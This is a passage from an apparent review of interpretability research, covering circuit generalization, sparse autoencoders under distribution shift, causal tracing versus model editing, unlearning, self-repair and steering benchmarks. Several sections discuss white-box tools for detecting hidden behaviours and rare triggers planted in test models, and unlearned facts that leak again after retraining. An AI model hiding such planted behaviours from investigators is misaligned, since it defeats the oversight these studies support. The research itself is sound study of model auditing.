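Later research found the same weakness in other internal explanations, including circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in three language models on variants of the same task. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's preference for the right answer the circuit preserved by itself, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. In one task, the model reads what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the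 other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

A good score on a varied set of inputs doesn't rule this out. Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B and found a single circuit that scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the arithmetic. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The combined circuit seems to have contained two mechanisms, so its scores would be a poor guide to a third kind of question.

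In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use geometry to explain why sparse autoencoders and transcoders can be less faithful on unfamiliar text. These tools learn the directions that a model's activations use on familiar text, but a change of language, for example, can rotate those directions. Suppose familiar activations lie along one direction and new ones along another, 30 degrees away. A tool that has learned only the first direction misses sin²(30°), or 25%, of the new activations' squared length. More generally, Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss grows with the square of the distance between the old and new sets of directions.

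The paper also proposes a repair that rotates the tool's directions to fit activations from the new inputs. It needs no labels or further training, and in the paper's experiments it did at least as well as retraining the tool on the new data. But it requires a sample of the new inputs, so it can't be used to prepare an explanation for a change nobody has seen yet.

A correct observation about a component can be ambiguous. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine might respond to doctors or to men. Both explanations fit every sentence in the training data, but they make different predictions about a female doctor.

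### What the inside can reveal in advance

The best evidence for examining a model's internals comes from models that behave the same on familiar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The rules disagree about "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not properly nested.

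Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so a surrogate fitted to those strings would have been almost the same for all of them. On unfamiliar strings, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few classified strings by the first bracket alone, which they had not done on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues examined the models' attention on familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from the rest. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings, a difference that could not be predicted from their behaviour on familiar ones.

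It did so without identifying the mechanism. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Models with the other, more common type became better at it, so those heads worked against the rule even though they were a sign of it. A reliable correlation may therefore be enough to predict behaviour from a model's internals, but someone who disabled the more common type to weaken the rule would have strengthened it.

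The result has limited practical use because Li and colleagues could check the link between heads and rules only with hundreds of models and prior knowledge of which strings would distinguish the rules. Anyone who thinks of trying "())(" can learn a lot about a model's rule from a few queries. Internal evidence would be more valuable if it helped people find such a string in the first place.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether one large model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer questions correctly. Their main method builds on interchange interventions. For a question about whether a price lies between two limits, they start with internal variables that earlier research had located. They take a variable's value from the new question, insert it into runs on familiar questions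 that the model answers correctly, and check whether the outputs change as the known algorithm predicts. If they do, the model is probably handling the new question in its usual way.

When Huang and colleagues changed the currency from dollars to lira, their method scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.63, as did a classifier trained on its activations at the end of the prompt. The method was the best on eight of ten such changes. On familiar questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it did no better than the model's confidence. It also requires someone to have already found the mechanism.

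### The effect of how researchers train test models

Most tests of white-box tools, including *Pando*, use models that researchers have given a known behaviour, often called model organisms. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the results depend on how researchers instil that behaviour. They gave small language models one of three harmless behaviours: believing false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They made 61 test models from two base models, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

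The tools then had to identify the habit from unrelated prompts. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified it 41.1% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 more models, some on the outputs of the first set and others on the outputs of models told to act out the habit. For the models trained on the first set's outputs, the oracle's average fell to 16.3%, although they showed the habit about as often as the first set.

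The habit also tended to be harder to find when it was mixed into a model's ordinary training than when it was added afterwards. Diluting the training data with unrelated text made the habit harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The order of the training data had little effect.

How well a white-box tool does therefore depends on more than the model's behaviour. *Pando* used one base model and one way of adding the hidden rule, so its ranking of tools might change with a different model or method. *Pando* describes its models as an easy case, and *The Model Organism Lottery* gives some reason to think that tools would do worse on behaviours that arise naturally. The strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* also came from comparing a test model with an earlier version that lacked the habit, which people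 investigating a commercial model often don't have.

But these experiments also show that internal evidence can add information missing from a model's outputs. On the unrelated prompts, the models' activations sometimes gave an investigator clues to the habit, while most of their outputs gave almost none.

### When imitation is the better predictor

A surrogate is usually the better choice when people can sample the model densely and future inputs will resemble past ones. A lender with a million recent decisions can fit a surrogate to most of them and measure its fidelity on the rest. This estimates how well the surrogate will predict next month's decisions, provided the applicants don't change much. Internal tools can improve little on such a surrogate, and in *Pando* their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

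A surrogate can miss a rare trigger and still have high average fidelity. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, 10,000 random queries have only about a 1% chance of including it. The behaviour may leave internal traces on ordinary inputs, as it did in some of the models with planted habits, and an investigator could use these traces to choose her queries.

When inputs shift, the advantage of examining a model's internals depends on when researchers measure them. A circuit or set of features fitted to familiar data can fail on new data just as a surrogate can. Huang and colleagues did better because they measured the model's internals on the new input. For most purposes, though, someone who has the new input can just run the model, so internal evidence helps mainly with what the answer doesn't show, such as whether it is correct.

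### A fair contest

None of these experiments tests both approaches under the conditions that suit them best. *Pando* did not let investigators choose their queries, and its new inputs were of a familiar kind. Li and colleagues used unfamiliar inputs but did not compare their method with that of an outsider searching for strings that would distinguish between the rules.

A fairer test would start with many models that behave alike on familiar inputs. Some would behave differently after a rare trigger, others would follow different rules on shifted inputs, and some would have no hidden behaviour. Researchers would train each type with several methods, including distillation, so that the result did not depend on any single method.

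Two teams would then study every model with the same time and computing budget. Both could choose their own queries and build surrogates, but only one could look inside the model. Each team would submit its explanation before seeing the test inputs, which a third group would choose. A separate predictor would use each explanation to predict the model's answers to familiar, triggered and shifted inputs. A copy of the predictor would make the same predictions using only a sample of the model's past answers.

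The organisers would repeat the contest with budgets of 10 to 100,000 queries and report the gain separately for each type of input. If the team with internal access lost its lead once both teams had enough well-chosen queries, a good imitation would be enough for prediction. If the lead persisted at the largest budget, for models trained in different ways, this would show that the internals held evidence about new cases that querying had not uncovered.

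## Whether finding the mechanism shows where to edit

In 2023 researchers found that knowing where a language model stores a fact is almost no help in deciding where to edit the model to change that fact. This was a direct test of an assumption behind early editing methods, that the part of a model that produces a fault is the part to change.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing is a way to find where a language model carries a fact while it answers a question. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

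1. They run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one position in the text and a few neighbouring layers they paste in the activations from the normal run. The remaining layers compute as usual.
4. They measure how much of the lost probability returns:

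   tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

If the pasted activations bring the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.461 / 0.922, or 0.5.

An editing method called ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its developers chose the layer using tracing results averaged over many facts. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they chose layer 6. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for a *particular* fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers, and scored each edit:

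rewrite score = (p of new answer after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the conditions, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

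Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that an edit can override a fact from a layer that plays no part in recalling it. Suppose layers 3, 4 and 5 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", and nothing adds to the score for "Paris". An edit that makes layer 9 add 10 to "Paris" changes the answer, even though layer 9 added nothing to either score before. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not necessarily where to edit it. They don't dismiss tracing, which helped show which word's representation to edit. They studied only short English prompts and two fairly small models.

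### Overriding a fact or removing it

After the edit to layer 9, layers 3 to 5 still produce a score of 6 for "Seattle". That may not matter to someone correcting an outdated fact, but it matters a great deal if the fact is a person's address, because a differently worded question might still get the model to reveal it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether choosing a better location makes an edit last. They argue that methods like causal tracing tend to pick out the components that turn a fact into an answer, since these affect the output most directly. They wanted instead to edit the earlier MLP layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these layers by training a simple classifier on the activations at each layer and noting where its accuracy rose sharply.

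They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Each time, they let training change only the components that one method had picked out, and they kept the number of trainable weights the same for tracing, lookup and random choices. Editing the lookup layers did best in three tests:

- When the question became multiple choice, the models gave the new answer far more often, more than 40% ahead of any other choice of location.
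- When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered about 20% of the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, they recovered as much as 63%.
- Classifiers found less trace of the original sport in the activations. After edits guided by tracing, they could still read it almost perfectly in the early layers.

This is compatible with the earlier result from Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that editing the locations identified by causal tracing often worked no better than training the whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether a model gives the new answer, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old one is gone. Location seems to matter more for removing the old answer.

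The advantage did not hold in every test. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. Retraining was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever layers had been edited. Finding the lookup layers also required manual analysis.

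### Unlearning when the location is known

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They tested the assumption that changing specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge, and report that it does not hold in controlled experiments. A survey, *SoK* (2025), describes similar experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing targeted ones.

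A negative result like this is hard to interpret because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. The location might be useless for editing, or the method for finding it might have failed. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights. The researchers then used several unlearning methods to make the models forget three of the groups, and checked which weights each method had changed.

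Their score is the probability that a weight storing the unwanted details shows more sign of the edit than a weight chosen from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the location of the details, which scored 0.915. But when the researchers trained the edited models further on other people's details and then questioned them repeatedly, the models edited with the location-based method leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details, models edited with either method resisted equally well.

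So engineers can hide a fact without changing the weights that store it, and knowing which weights those are can make its removal more durable. However, the experiment is designed so that the fact is stored in particular weights and the details worth keeping are stored in others. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not separate memories this clearly.

Other work suggests that the answer varies between models and even between similar tasks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines how a model updates an internal record of a changing state. Cutting a single connection removed 94% of the effect under study in one task, but no single component accounted for more than 24% in a closely related task. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looks at models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to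 right. Across layers, tracing results correlated with the success of edits at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, even though three different ways of locating the fact agreed with one another in both models.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a paper on the failures of AI agents, reports a similar experience. Confining an edit to the causally important layers had opposite results in two models. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting the result in further models, and both failed. They didn't propose a third because they judged five models too few to keep adjusting rules to.

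Many behaviours may also share a correctly identified location. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap substantially across tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but change from one example to the next. Editing the components may therefore damage other tasks, and editing the neurons may correct only some cases. The damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that, with the same data and three unlearning algorithms, models whose representations overlap less can forget unwanted material with less damage to the rest.

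Some researchers now supplement tracing with tests on the weights. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with transplanting weights to find where models that handle text and images store people's identities. The layers found this way were important for making a model forget selected people without using examples of what it should retain.

### Two features for "green"

An engineer with a short list of parts may still be unable to tell from their descriptions which one to change. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results. They asked a model for the colour of grass and looked at the transcoder features that became active. Two looked almost the same. Both responded to text about green, directly promoted words for green, and were active at the same point in the prompt, in similar layers.

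Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A had no effect, because the two connect to different later features. Feature B leads to features for naming colours in many languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". Feature A leads to features for hex codes, the six-character labels that web designers use for colours. If A is about hex codes, inhibiting it should change the answer to a question about them. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A did change its answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

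To see whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely, and scored the place it gave to the right one:

normalised rank = (place − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

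A score of 0 is perfect, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing. Adding connections to them improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355. In a group of five, that would move the right feature from an average rank of about 2.8 to about 2.4, which is still not accurate enough for choosing an edit. Ten groups is also a small sample.

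Connections might be at least as useful for predicting side effects. Feature B leads to colour names in several languages, so an engineer who permanently inhibited it should expect many answers unrelated to grass to change.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

Inhibiting feature A had no effect because A played no part in the answer. The same null result can come from a part that does all the work. Consider one more version of the lender's model, network 8, with a main refusal unit h = a and a backup unit

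k = ReLU(a − h)

The network refuses the loan if 2h + 2k is at least 1. For a flagged applicant, h is 1 and k is 0, so the sum is 2 and h is the sole cause of the refusal. If an engineer sets h to 0, k becomes 1, the sum is still 2, and the network still refuses. Unlike the duplicate unit in network 2, the backup unit k stays at 0 until she edits h, so switching off k alone also changes nothing.

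Real models contain something similar. GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink with the help of three attention heads that promote "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's raw output score is normally 2.57 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

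Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model can all fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their remedy is to remove the known cause first and see which other parts become more important:

growth = (effect of removing a part once the main cause is gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

In network 8, if we measure effects on the refusal sum, k has a growth of 2 − 0 = 2, while a disconnected unit would have a growth of 0. In GPT-2, this measure scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. But the measure works only if someone has already found the main heads.

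Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. By that definition, h is no more necessary for the refusal here than it was in network 2, although at least one of h and k must be able to act. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which described self-repair in language models, raises the same difficulty about responsibility, because a researcher could name either the part that acts in the intact network or the parts that take over. Researchers who claim that a part is or isn't necessary should therefore state which other parts they left free to respond.

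Self-repair is rarely as complete as in network 8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds it in the later layers of many models but describes it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that it follows a simple rule and that nothing switches on. In their account, some parts push against the main cause all the time, and an ablation releases this pressure. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, and changed the signal in the main neurons by degrees. A later part's contribution then followed a straight line:

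contribution = b + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose b is 1 and γ is −3. The part contributes −2 in the intact model, working against the correct verdict, and +1 once the signal is gone. Someone who looked only at the ablated model would think that a dormant part had become active and begun to support the correct verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines using three values of λ and predicted contributions at two values in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the main cause. The slope's size was also related to how strongly the weights connected the two parts. If this holds more widely, engineers could estimate before editing a model how much it will compensate. So far the evidence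 comes from one type of judgement and a well-known circuit in GPT-2, and the lines stop fitting when the signal goes far beyond its normal range.

### Scoring an estimate by the edit it guides

Since a correct location doesn't guarantee a good edit, some researchers propose to judge an internal estimate by the interventions it leads to. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats the effects of a model's parts as unknowns that experiments reveal in combination:

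y = Ax + w

Each row of A records which parts one experiment changed, y holds the measured results, x holds the effects to be estimated, and w is the part of the results that the estimates don't explain. Researchers fit x on some interventions and test it on others.

Such an estimate fails for Network 8. Removing h or k alone has an effect of 0, so adding the effects predicts 0 for removing both, but the true effect is 2. No separate values for h and k can fit all three results, so the estimate needs an extra term for the pair. Erramilli found that GPT-2's name-completion heads also required terms for combinations. But for refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, simple addition explained 98.3% of the variation in new interventions, and adding terms for pairs brought no detectable improvement.

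The same work tests steering in a small artificial system with known internal states. Across ten estimates of the state, larger errors were associated with worse control (rank correlation 0.95). But an intervention could bring the target closer to its intended value while disturbing another state more than before, which measuring only the target would not reveal.

A more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better choice. In *ObserverBench* (2026), Erramilli set a task in which a method must choose heads to remove from GPT-2 so that its preference for the right name falls by a fixed amount, say 1, on every prompt. Suppose removing one set of heads always lowers the preference by 1, while removing another lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, but the second is off by 1 every time. In general,

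average miss = |average effect − target| + penalty for variation between prompts

Including combinations of heads reduced the error in predicting average effects from 0.486 to 0.395, but the chosen interventions' average distance from the target stayed at about 1.02. In a later test with a target of 1, a method trained to predict this distance did better (0.891) than one that predicted average effects (1.093).

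Leaving the model unedited in that test would have missed by exactly 1, so the interventions chosen from average effects were worse than no edit. With a target of 0.5, even the better method missed by 46.2% more than leaving the model unedited. An evaluation that requires every method to make some edit would not show this.

Erramilli also works out that an estimate used for steering only needs to be right about the model's starting point and the directions in which the allowed edits can move it. If the estimate of the starting point is off by 0.2, a controller can keep adjusting the model until the estimate matches the target and still leave the model 0.2 away.

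### Predictions registered before the edit

None of these experiments tests whether knowing a mechanism lets people forecast everything an edit will do. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Predictive Memory Localization*. For each of 3,000 questions, they found directions in a model's activations that were associated with the answer and steered along them at several strengths. They counted a result as clean if the answer shifted as intended without much damage to related knowledge or general abilities. Then they tried to predict the results of strong steering from different kinds of evidence.

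Information about where and how the model represented the answer hardly helped predict the results of editing. In one comparison on 500 of the questions, a predictor with only basic information scored 0.670 for clean results, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the location evidence left the score at 0.670, while including the model's measured response to a weak trial dose raised it to 0.783. For damage to related knowledge, the score was 0.577 with basic information, 0.568 with the location evidence and 0.840 with the trial response.

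The researchers therefore learned more from a small trial than from the location, particularly about side effects. However, the trial responses were only weakly related to the success of permanent weight edits with ROME. Jing and colleagues also measured changes in the probabilities of set answers, and they don't claim reliable control over what a model writes.

A decisive test would extend this to explanations of mechanisms and to permanent edits. Before changing a model, one team would use its account of the mechanism to choose an edit. It would register how much it expected the target behaviour to change, including on reworded prompts and after retraining, and how much it expected a long list of other behaviours to change. A separate group would add behaviours to the list, so that the team couldn't leave out the ones it expected to damage. Suppose the team predicts that a lender's refusals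 based on postcode will fall by 80 percentage points and that fraud alarms won't change. If the refusals fall by 75 points and the alarms by 30, the forecast is off by 5 points on the target and by 30 on the side effect.

Other teams would forecast the effects of the same edits without knowing the mechanism, using either a weaker trial edit or the average results of past edits at that layer. As controls, the organisers would make edits of equal size in random places and leave some models unedited. They would include models like those in *LACUNA*, where they know the right location to edit, and ordinary models, which may have no right location.

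If the first team chose better edits than random selection would and forecast their side effects better than the teams without the mechanism, its account of the mechanism would have shown where to edit. If it chose good edits but forecast their side effects no better than a trial dose did, the mechanism would help engineers find candidates, but they would still have to try each one. If edits at random places worked as well, the account might correctly describe how the model works without helping engineers change it.

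## Whether explanation-guided corrections beat other corrections

Even if an explanation leads an engineer to a good edit, it may not be worth the effort, because she could instead reword the model's instructions, train it further or replace it with a new network. To choose, she needs to know how often each correction fixes the target behaviour, how much it damages the model's other behaviour, and whether it lasts when the inputs change or someone trains the model again.

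### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared the main options on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. The 500 concepts came from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features and their descriptions, so each concept had a feature to steer with. Methods that needed training data got up to 144 example texts per concept.

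A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for addressing the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any of the three marks is 0. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the request scores 0. The score therefore measures success on the target and some of the damage.

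| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (small trained changes to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

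The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the autoencoder features scored 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at the other. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at addressing the request.

Wu and colleagues also used the example texts to choose features, taking for each concept the feature that best distinguished texts containing it from texts without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.917 at detecting the concept, compared with 0.695 for the features chosen by description. They were slightly worse at steering, with a score of 0.157. Zou and colleagues had warned of this gap between detecting a concept and steering it.

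Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which came from an automatic process that tends to capture particular words and miss broader ideas. Prompting also had an advantage because the developers had trained both models to follow instructions. An engineer who wants the best correction has no reason to discount that advantage, but she may care that users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, which the benchmark didn't test.

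### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, thought that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model write certain words. Few features do both well. When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature that responded to the word "primary", the model eventually wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature that promoted words for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

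To test for an output feature, they run the model once on a neutral opening ("In my experience,") with the feature amplified, and measure how far the words associated with the feature rise among the model's predictions. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features that did well on this test raised the AxBench score to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other. These scores are two to three times what Wu and colleagues had reported, and not far below LoRA's.

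The improvement is smaller than it looks. Arad and colleagues' rerun without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for only part of the rise. The filter also removes concepts whose features did badly, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Filtering doesn't help an engineer who needs one of the removed concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead improved the descriptions by matching features to the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering did about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but still worse than prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' test helped only modestly. The tags are simple topics, such as baseball, which also made prompting easier. Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering a controlled form of damage,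 more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach, and that adding closely related features can help.

### Counting more of the damage

By 2026 some forms of steering could beat prompting on scores like these. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effects inside the model. In one test, the version that intervenes at every layer beat prompting on all three models.

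Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, then compared 23 methods, including this one, on a longer list of side effects. They used the same two Gemma models and measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and other properties before and after each intervention. No form of activation steering beat prompting at expressing the concept without also causing more damage overall, on either model. Methods with a trained intervention generally did better than those that took a direction straight from the activations or from an autoencoder.

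They also checked whether the effect lasted when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table shows some results for the smaller model. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scales, and the last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained in the new languages.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Overall gain retained |
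|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Steering that mimics a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The concept usually persisted when the language changed, but the damage tended to increase. The table omits autoencoder features because they improved the overall score by less than 0.1, too little to calculate a meaningful share.

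Steering does let the engineer adjust its strength, which a prompt doesn't. If she wants the concept expressed as strongly as possible and can accept less relevant answers, the method that mimics a prompt is the better choice. Yang and colleagues also gave equal weight to eleven kinds of damage when they compared the methods overall, and someone correcting a medical model might weight them differently. They chose autoencoder features by description or by how well the features detected a concept, so they did not test the selection method that Arad and colleagues recommend.

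*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether engineers could predict the side effects of steering from the similarity between behaviours' directions in the model. Across 67 behaviours in three open models, this similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. One reason may be that similarity is symmetric, while many of the effects weren't. Steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A. The paper's own forecasting method did much better at ranking the side effects and predicting whether each behaviour would strengthen or weaken, so engineers may be able to anticipate damage without a full account of the mechanism.

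In all these benchmarks, the desired change was to add a concept the researchers had already named, which is different from correcting a fault whose cause is unknown.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that used only gender would get every training example right. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it would score 50% overall and 0% on male nurses.

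Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. They found the autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. For each feature, they read texts that activated it, looked at the words it affected, and judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promoted language associated with women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
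4. Optionally, they trained the classifier again on the same biased data, with the features still at zero.

They never used labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. A surrogate fitted to the classifier's answers on the training data could not have shown whether the classifier relied on gender or profession, because both predict its answers equally well on that data.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models, up to Gemma-2-9B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, with accuracy for the lowest-scoring group (such as male nurses) in brackets.

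| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% (24.4%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% (76.0%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% (89.0%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% (91.9%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

After the full procedure, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. The correction also survived retraining on data in which gender perfectly predicted the label. On Pythia-70M, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time at first, 54.0% after the edit and 52.0% after retraining, where 50% means no connection. This is good evidence that the correction persists as long as the features remain switched off.

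Yin and colleagues found the features faster with their own method, CircuitLasso. It fits a sparse linear model that predicts the classifier's target from the autoencoder features, so it is itself a surrogate, but its inputs come from inside the network. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading the features. The final accuracy was 96.9%.

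The circuit may not have been essential, though. Two simpler methods, one of which used the same kind of autoencoder features without tracing a circuit, reached about 95% on Gemma-2-9B and did as well for the worst-served group. On Pythia-70M, both scored only 83% to 84%. Yin and colleagues attribute their small advantage to working with separate, readable features rather than to the circuit.

Neither study compared its results with an obvious correction that doesn't require looking inside the model, which is to train on both the original biographies and copies with the pronouns and names swapped. That might work just as well for gender, but someone would have to suspect gender first, whereas Marks and colleagues could have found an unexpected cue while reading the features. The classifier does only one task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the same procedure would damage a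 general-purpose model.

### Copying a model without its old weights

Imitation can also correct a model if a distilled copy, trained on its outputs, replaces it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English and Korean and then tried to remove the Korean. They first chose an ideal target, a model of the same size that had never seen Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the target's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

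Then they trained both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the model that had never seen it, although the two had behaved alike beforehand. A third network, which had started from random weights and been trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The same thing happened when the removed skill was multiplication and division.

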